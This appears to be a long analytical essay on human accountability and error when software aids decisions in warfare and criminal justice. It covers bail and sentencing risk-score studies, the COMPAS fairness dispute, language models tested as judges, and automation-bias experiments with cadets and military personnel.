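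In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her correctly and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road before the crash. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove well, and had stopped sending a second person to help.

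An officer who has one minute to approve each target is less able to prevent a mistake than Vasquez, who could at least have watched the road. Filler describes how senior leaders can shift blame down to operators by claiming they lacked knowledge or control, which he calls "moral car washing". An army that appoints somebody to answer for a weapon may close the accountability gap but also create a moral crumple zone. It can avoid the second outcome by choosing someone with the power to change how the weapon is used, such as the commander who decides how many targets each officer must review.

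### Why judges rarely pay

Courts are a poor example of personal accountability. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, even malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl at her mother's request, without a hearing. The girl believed she was having her appendix removed. The usual defence of immunity is that judges who feared lawsuits would favour whoever was most likely to sue.

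So if accountability means personal punishment, replacing a judge with a program would remove very little of it. But a judge gives reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal, and in some states voters can remove a judge from office. A higher court could also hear an appeal against a program's decision, but the appeal would be useful only if the defendant could find out what had gone wrong.

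Trade secrets can prevent this. The company behind COMPAS, the instrument in *State v. Loomis*, does not publish the weights in its formula. The American law professor Rebecca Wexler has described how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high score. He discovered that someone had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but without the weights he couldn't show how much the error had affected his score. People made the decision and could have corrected it, so this was not a gap in Sparrow's sense, but Rodríguez had no good way to hold them to account.

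A state can compensate people for a wrong decision without finding anyone at fault. Germany generally pays people 75 euros for each day they spent in custody if a court later acquits them, without requiring them to prove that a judge did anything wrong. Such a scheme works the same way whether a judge or a program made the mistake.

### One mistake under three arrangements

Suppose targeting software mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, and a strike kills four farmers. The maker's test report had mentioned this flaw, but the office that bought the software never passed the report on.

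Suppose a court database wrongly attributes another man's jail sentence to the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car, because the two men have the same name. That error is enough to raise his score to the level at which New Jersey's framework recommends jail. The table shows who should answer first.

| Human role | Mistaken strike | Mistaken detention |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The officer who approved it, given enough time and a clear picture; otherwise the superiors who set the pace | The judge, who must give reasons and face an appeal |
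| On the loop | The officer who could have stopped it, given enough warning; otherwise the commander who chose the automatic mode | The judge who could have cancelled the order, given the file in time; otherwise the officials who set up the system |
| Out of the loop | The commander who launched the weapon, for taking the risk | The officials who let software order detention |

The strike is probably not a war crime under any of the three arrangements, because nobody meant to kill farmers or knew it would happen. The office that kept the report to itself may deserve more blame than anyone listed in the table. The state's position is also much the same under each arrangement. Its forces had the report and did not use it, so the families can argue that the state failed to take the precautions the law requires.

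The human role matters more if children are sitting on the pipes. An officer in the loop who sees them and approves the strike anyway may be convicted of a war crime. With nobody in the loop, nobody sees the children, and the army loses both a person who could be held responsible and, more importantly for the children, one who might have refused to fire.

The on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop versions of the detention are hypothetical, since American courts do not let software jail people. In all three versions, the man's chances of release depend mainly on whether he can prove the error and how soon someone with the power to release him hears his challenge. Because the Public Safety Assessment's weights are published, his lawyer can show that the false entry changed his score. If a program jailed him without a hearing but a judge heard his challenge two days later, he might be free sooner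 than if a judge trusted the false record and he waited three weeks for an appeal.

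## How algorithms compare with judges

The best evidence on whether algorithms make fewer mistakes than judges comes from bail decisions. Researchers have tested whether risk scores predict behaviour, whether following the scores would beat judges working alone, and whether judges decide better when they see the scores. In a review of this research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that success in one test doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, an accurate score won't improve decisions if judges ignore it.

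The scores predict behaviour, though not very well. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble after release had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.7, an instrument ranks about three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

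Judges don't write down a score for each defendant, so nobody can calculate the same number for them. Researchers have to compare decisions instead, which is harder.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants and releases the other 70, 14 of whom miss a hearing. A program would also jail 30, but only 15 of the people the judge jailed. The judge released the other 15, and 6 of them miss a hearing.

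The program would therefore release 55 people whom the judge also released, of whom 8 missed a hearing, and 15 whom the judge jailed. Nobody knows how many of those 15 would have missed a hearing, because they were in jail. If 3 would have, the program's total is 11, which is better than the judge's, but if 10 would have, its total is 18, which is worse.

The 15 might not have behaved like released people with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that the record doesn't contain, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

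Judges may also have other aims. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant's children have nobody else to look after them may have judged the risk correctly. A researcher who counts that decision as a bad prediction will underestimate the judge's skill.

### A simulation with New York's bail records

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to solve these problems. It uses records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that New York judges were supposed to base release on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. This rule makes it less likely that judges were pursuing some other aim, though it doesn't rule it out.

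Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their test relied on the fact that courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others.

For example, lenient judges might release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges 80, with cases assigned by chance so that both groups see similar defendants. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 and let the program choose 10 more to jail. Because they know how all 90 behaved, they can count the missed hearings among the remaining 80 without guessing what a jailed person would have done. They then compare that count with the one for the strict judges' 80. If the program's group missed fewer hearings, the program chose better than the strict judges did.

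This method can only simulate making lenient judges stricter. To simulate a program that decides every case, the researchers also had to make assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and they tried several.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. A city could not get both gains in full, but it could get a smaller amount of each. "Crime" here mostly means missing a hearing, so the first figure does not measure the reduction in offenses such as robbery. In the simulation, these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

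The New York judges had trouble mainly with risky defendants. When strict judges jailed more people, they drew the additional defendants from the whole range of risk instead of choosing the riskiest of those left. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, a mistake Sunstein calls "current offense bias". A program trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their usual practice without the variation from one day or one judge to the next.

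This is strong evidence that the judges were missing useful information in their own records. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a courtroom, because no judge used the program, and a judge who did could have rejected its advice.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial tested how one judge used the PSA in real cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In each case, the judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants go home on a promise to return.

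*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 | 173 |
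| Signature bond, against the PSA | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, against the PSA | 89 | 70 |
| **Total** | **943** | **948** |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70 to 76 percent. With or without seeing it, the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases, while the PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third.

Random assignment lets researchers measure whether the PSA helped, despite the missing outcomes. It should give both groups about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. So if the judge with the PSA gives signature bonds to more of these people, the judge must be imposing needless cash bail on fewer of them.

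The PSA made no significant difference to how often the judge imposed needless cash bail, or to how many people committed new offences after getting a signature bond. This was also true among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. One likely reason is that the PSA changed few of the judge's decisions.

It is harder to say how the PSA would have done alone, because it never decided a case. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst it could have done. The real counts for the judge without the PSA, plus one invented number, illustrate the method.

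When the judge and the PSA agree, they are both right or both wrong, so comparing their accuracy requires only the cases where they disagree. In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the researchers know how those people behaved. Suppose police arrested 60 of them again. Following the PSA would then have corrected 60 mistakes but imposed needless cash bail on the other 135 people.

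In another 89 cases the judge imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers consider both extremes:

- If none of the 89 would have been in trouble, following the PSA would have spared all of them needless cash bail. Overall, it would have made 14 fewer mistakes than the judge.
- If all 89 would have been in trouble, following the PSA would have added 89 mistakes, for a total of 164 more than the judge.

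Counting all mistakes, the PSA could be anywhere from better than the judge to much worse. But it would impose needless cash bail in 46 to 135 more cases than the judge, so on that measure it does worse whatever the 89 would have done. The researchers narrowed such ranges further by using both halves of the trial. When the judge had the PSA, they released some kinds of people they tended not to release without it, and how those people behaved is evidence about similar people in the other half.

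The actual results had the same pattern. The PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail, while the difference in wrongly granted signature bonds was unclear. For new arrests, it is clear that the judge did better overall only if one needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, it is unclear who did better. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. For missed hearings and new violent arrests, the PSA would have made more mistakes even if both kinds of mistake counted equally.

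The researchers also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its advice was harsher than the judge's too. Models have improved a lot since then. A newer model might have used the facts better, and someone could have told it to be more lenient, but it would still have had only a short list of facts about age, charges and criminal record, and not what the judge heard in court.

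These findings concern one judge in one county, and the analysis covers only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Cash bail is also not the same as jail, because some people pay it and go home. Still, the only randomised trial of such a tool with real judicial decisions does not support introducing the PSA to make decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule would be to show the judge the PSA only for defendants with high scores and a violence flag. Even that rule would have prevented only about one mistake in 100 cases.

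### When judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges had long received risk scores and often overruled them.

They compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or committed a new offence if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge therefore does worse in this comparison only by choosing the wrong people to release, not by being more lenient than the tool.

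Some people with low scores were in jail, so the researchers used differences between judges to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Suppose judges who release 80 percent of low-scoring defendants see 10 percent of them get into trouble, and judges who release 90 percent see 11 percent. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see 12 percent. The method depends on the trend continuing, but the researchers got similar results from several ways of extending it.

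On average, overruling the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people committing misconduct for every 1,000 released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. The other 10 percent did better than the score. Angelova and colleagues found in an earlier draft that these judges also narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the weaker judges widened it.

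The good judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, and their politics and leniency were similar. Far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, which was the only clear difference in background. They overruled the score about as often as the other judges did, and for people with similar records, so their advantage seems to have come from how they used information that the score left out.

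For example, weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. They also became more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk people after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they attached more importance to race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to set cash bail.

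These results seem to contradict Dane County, but a tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice if its threshold is too strict. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released:

| Who gets cash bail | Number of people | Needless cash bail | Arrests after release | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's choice | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Everyone for whom the tool recommends it | 36 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
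| The 25 with the highest scores | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

This tool does worse than the judge when its recommendations are followed exactly, but better with a more lenient threshold. Angelova and colleagues made the kind of comparison in the bottom row, while the Wisconsin researchers tested the PSA with the threshold that local officials had set. It is also possible that the Dane County judge was as good as the best tenth of judges in the other city.

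### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has used risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But they did not detect a fall in imprisonment or a gain in public safety, and they reported in an earlier version of the paper that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

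Judges' leniency towards young people is part of the explanation. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence for this reason may fully agree with the tool's prediction. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have mistaken such leniency for bad prediction.

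More troublingly, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black offenders longer sentences, which may reflect bias. The discretion that let judges take youth into account may also have allowed discrimination.

In a simulation, strictly following the tool's recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. That is roughly what Virginia's legislature wanted, so the judges' discretion may have defeated the purpose of the law. Whether this was bad depends on who should decide how much a young offender's age matters, the legislature or the judge.

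The fading use of the scores suggests that judges don't inevitably become dependent on a tool, but a recommendation can still influence them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One explanation is that a lenient recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if someone they release commits a crime.

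### The dispute over COMPAS

A risk score can be accurate on average and still disadvantage one group. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants but 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

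Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a judge would have been wrong to treat these ratings as exaggerated for Black defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct. They differ because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. The arithmetic is easier to see with a larger gap. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

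| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| **Share of harmless people flagged** | **40%** | **10%** |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. The general formula is:

share of harmless people flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

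Here p is the share of the group that will reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If v and c are the same for two groups but p is different, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged must also differ, unless everyone flagged reoffends. A court could equalise that share by flagging fewer people in group A, but then it would miss more of that group's reoffenders, or the share of flagged people who reoffend would differ between the groups.

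Neither better software nor a human judge can remove this conflict while prediction stays imperfect and the groups' rates differ, because the same arithmetic applies to both. The dispute therefore gives little reason to prefer judges to scores as such. It is a good reason to publish error rates by group, which is much easier to do for a score.

The underlying rates may also be wrong. If two groups commit the same number of crimes but police catch members of one group twice as often, a tool trained on the records will give that group higher scores. The scores will look accurate when researchers check them against later arrests, because the same policing produced those arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in research that counts missed hearings, which depend less on where police patrol.

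### Language models as judges

Language models, unlike risk scores, can apply legal rules to a written case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect on them. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and of law students in the same experiment. Changing GPT-4o's instructions didn't make it behave more like the judges.

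People who value mercy in judges can cite this result, and so can people who think judges bend the law for defendants they like. The experiment had no agreed right answer, so it doesn't show who decided the appeal better.

A later experiment comes closer to testing accuracy because the question, which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, has fairly definite rules. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner.

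Posner doubts that this makes them good judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, he said, and few people would want them as judges. But for a question like this one, most litigants would surely prefer a rigid student who got the answer right to an experienced judge who didn't. Posner's doubt has more force in sentencing, where a judge has to choose within the wide range the rules allow. Both experiments also gave the facts in writing, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe.

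A trial by Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, was much larger than either and tested language models as assistants. They randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. Another got the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the general course alone. The judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and drafting, and those trained to use it did so about four times as much as those given it with only the general course.

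A district with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the training resolved 6.3 percent more cases. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the speed didn't make the rulings worse. But people may accept a bad ruling because they can't afford an appeal, so the study is much better evidence about speed than about accuracy. Speed matters a great deal in a country with over two million pending cases, especially to someone waiting in jail for a trial.

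### Why the results differ and what accuracy leaves out

Sophistication may not explain why New York's program did well and the simpler PSA did badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that modern machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. A criminal record contains few facts, so a complicated program has little information to use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one real use of advanced machine learning for such predictions, by Pennsylvania's parole board.

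Differences between judges probably matter more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated from the New York data that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when an algorithm took over the decisions where those mistakes occurred, but when it took over every decision the effects were mixed and depended on how bad each kind of mistake was thought to be. A court deciding whether to rely on a score therefore has to test its own judges with its own threshold, since the results from New York and Dane County don't show how good those judges are.

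Even a court that did this would learn only about the outcome it measured. If it counted a needless night in jail and a needless month as one mistake each, it would miss most of the harm, as it would if it counted a missed hearing and a shooting alike. Someone also has to decide what the prediction is for. One defendant may miss court because he has fled and another because he couldn't afford the bus, and a program that correctly predicts both absences may give them the same score. Jailing both men would get them to court, but paying the second man's bus fare would be enough to get him there.

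## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Courts and armies that use imperfect software usually count on a person to correct it. Whether that person reduces the number of mistakes depends on three rates. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

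The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts those the reviewer adds. Review reduces mistakes only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose software classifies 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 50 wrong, so e is 5 percent. A reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents 25 mistakes. But if the reviewer also wrongly changes more than 25 of the 950 correct answers, about 2.6 percent, the army would do better without the review. If better software gets only 10 wrong, the same reviewer prevents 5 mistakes, and the review does more harm than good if the reviewer wrongly changes more than 5 of the 990 correct answers, about 0.5 percent.

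So reviewers have to be more careful as machines improve, but they may become less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the reviewer of the better software caught only a fifth of its errors, the limit on f would fall to about 0.2 percent.

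The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them civilian vehicles, and an officer can only approve or reject each strike. The officer rejects 25 of the civilian vehicles but also 95 of the 950 military ones. Mistakes rise from 50 to 120, but wrongful strikes fall from 50 to 25. The review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than 3.8 times (95 divided by 25) as bad as a missed target, and in most wars it probably is.

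The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong answer produces a right one. That holds for a yes-or-no question but not for a prison sentence, since a judge may replace one bad sentence with another. And the formula leaves out everything a reviewer does besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons or deterring misuse.

Few organisations know their own c and f, because measuring them requires knowing the right answer in each case. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

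### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission.

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants did a simulated flying task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People who had the computer missed events that it did not report, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring part of the task.

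That computer was primitive by today's standards and the participants were not professional pilots, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about present systems. But the distinction matters for any rule requiring a person to approve each decision, because such a rule mainly addresses errors of commission. An officer who reviews proposed targets can reject a school that the software has labelled a barracks. But if the software correctly finds a barracks and overlooks the school next door, the officer sees nothing on the screen that would prompt a search for one.

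### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with future military officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a short survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

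After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten timed rounds. The cadet answered and then, in most rounds, received advice from what the survey called an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer:

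| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the middle result automation bias and the bottom one algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are much less prone to automation bias than the public but about equally averse to algorithms, and that aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups.

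These percentages are shares of all the trials counted, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Both rates are about twice those in the table, though cadets still did much better than the public.

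The finding about aversion is much weaker, because the researchers measured aversion only by whether people kept their first answer. The number of trials almost equals the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice. Keeping a right answer that matches the advice is not aversion to algorithms.

The cadets' scores support this reading. About 258 of their 516 trials should have had correct advice. If all 229 cases of "aversion" were real rejections, the cadets would have answered almost nine out of ten of those trials wrongly, despite the correct advice. Yet they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right without any advice. In most of the 229 cases, therefore, the cadet probably agreed with the computer. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they reject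 much good advice.

It doesn't give a value for c either. Cadets whose own first answer matched the wrong advice also had no reason to switch, and they did not catch the error.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored about twice as high as the public on questions about it. But once the researchers separated cadets from the public, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. If learning about AI protected people, one would expect those with more background in it to follow wrong advice less often.

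The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from an adviser of unknown quality. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

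The cadets' response to the adviser's description is better evidence of good judgment. Averaged over AI and human advisers, they changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. It is sensible to rely more on a tested system, but in the experiment the advice was no better when it came with that description. Officers with this habit will do well only if their army describes its software honestly.

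The experiment differed from real targeting in ways that could matter. The cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software often sees its recommendation first. Long experience of a system being right tends to make people stop checking it, and the cadets had no such experience. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after advice had arrived. The cadets also may not be typical soldiers. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

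### A little knowledge

The public sample came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did the same aircraft task.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly matched this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with more and 16 percent for those with the most.

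The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. A group that switched 16 percent of the time might have been choosing well or just stubborn. The curve shows which groups follow AI advice more often, not which are better at telling when it is wrong.

People also switched more when the picture was harder to read, and less if they had done well in practice. Both are reasonable, but they create a problem for human review because people rely most on the machine in the hardest cases, where they are least able to check it.

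### Soldiers who trust the machine less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a close copy of a real military decision-support system and found the opposite of automation bias. The study included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants got more detail about the evidence. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but objects to the common assumption that officers will approve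 whatever software recommends.

He is right that the assumption needs evidence, and an experiment with this many military personnel seriously challenges it. But officers can be less willing to approve strikes without being better at catching errors. Suppose they approve 90 of 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 80 of 100 proposed by software. If the ten extra refusals are all wrong targets, the officers' suspicion has saved lives. If the refusals are spread evenly over right and wrong targets, suspicion has raised both c and f, and when the software is usually right, most of the extra refusals will be of correct targets.

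More detail could help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, or it could merely reassure them. An increase in approvals fits both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to give officers a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each the officers approve.

The participants also judged hypothetical strikes, with no superiors demanding more targets and no colleague's death on their minds. Officers who are careful in an experiment may become careless by their two-hundredth target of the week, so the results do not establish how officers behaved in Gaza.

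### Risk scores and race

In criminal justice, a reviewer can also treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read descriptions of real defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw a computer's risk score. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to use the score well.

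People who saw the score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone, because their changes to its predictions added more error than they removed. They were also poor at judging the score's accuracy and their own, which makes it hard to know when to overrule the score.

Whether this counts as success depends on the alternative. People who saw the score decided more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the score would have alone. A court that keeps a judge for other reasons, such as hearing the defendant, only needs to make the first comparison.

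The score also influenced predictions differently by race. Participants were more inclined to raise their estimate of risk for Black defendants when the score was high, and more inclined to lower it for white defendants when the score was low. Suppose people would guess a 30 percent risk for each of two defendants, one Black and one white, and the tool gives both 40 percent. If people then raise their guess to 38 percent for the Black defendant and 34 percent for the white one, they create a gap that was in neither the score nor their first guesses, and testing the tool by itself would not reveal it.

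The evidence on race is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants in this experiment, and that the racial disparity concerned high-risk defendants. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) cites another online experiment, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which race did not affect people's predictions. The harm is therefore that some defendants benefit less than others and some may be treated worse, not that errors increase in general.

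In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked participants both to predict risk and to decide whom to release (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2021). Seeing a score made participants react more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention. People may give a precise percentage more weight than the defendant's job or children because those have no number attached. A more accurate prediction can then lead them to a decision they would have considered too harsh if they had thought it over without a number.

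Unlike paid volunteers on a website, judges have experience, see the defendant and have to defend their decisions. Some of the pattern may still carry over, since judges in Virginia tended to give Black offenders longer sentences when departing from the score's recommendation. But judges may respond less to scores than volunteers do, or more if they fear blame for ignoring them. Even volunteers do not always respond much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases.

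### Two Patriots and an airliner

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen in the jet. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy jet that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

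Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones were both at fault, and the units habitually relied on automatic settings. These accidents are often-cited examples of too much trust in a machine, but the Tornado's crew might have died even if the battery's soldiers had been more sceptical. According to the British military inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. The soldiers also had little training in recognising false alarms.

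A sceptical soldier in that position had little means of checking the warning. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado, but the soldiers could have died if the missile had been real. Petrov faced a similar choice but had better reasons to doubt his warning.

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is the usual example of the opposite mistake. According to the US Navy's inquiry, Aegis, the combat system of the USS Vincennes, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a transponder code of the kind that airliners use. But Aegis did not label it an airliner, so the crew had to work that out from the data while their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Kahn and colleagues make a stronger claim than the inquiry supports when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

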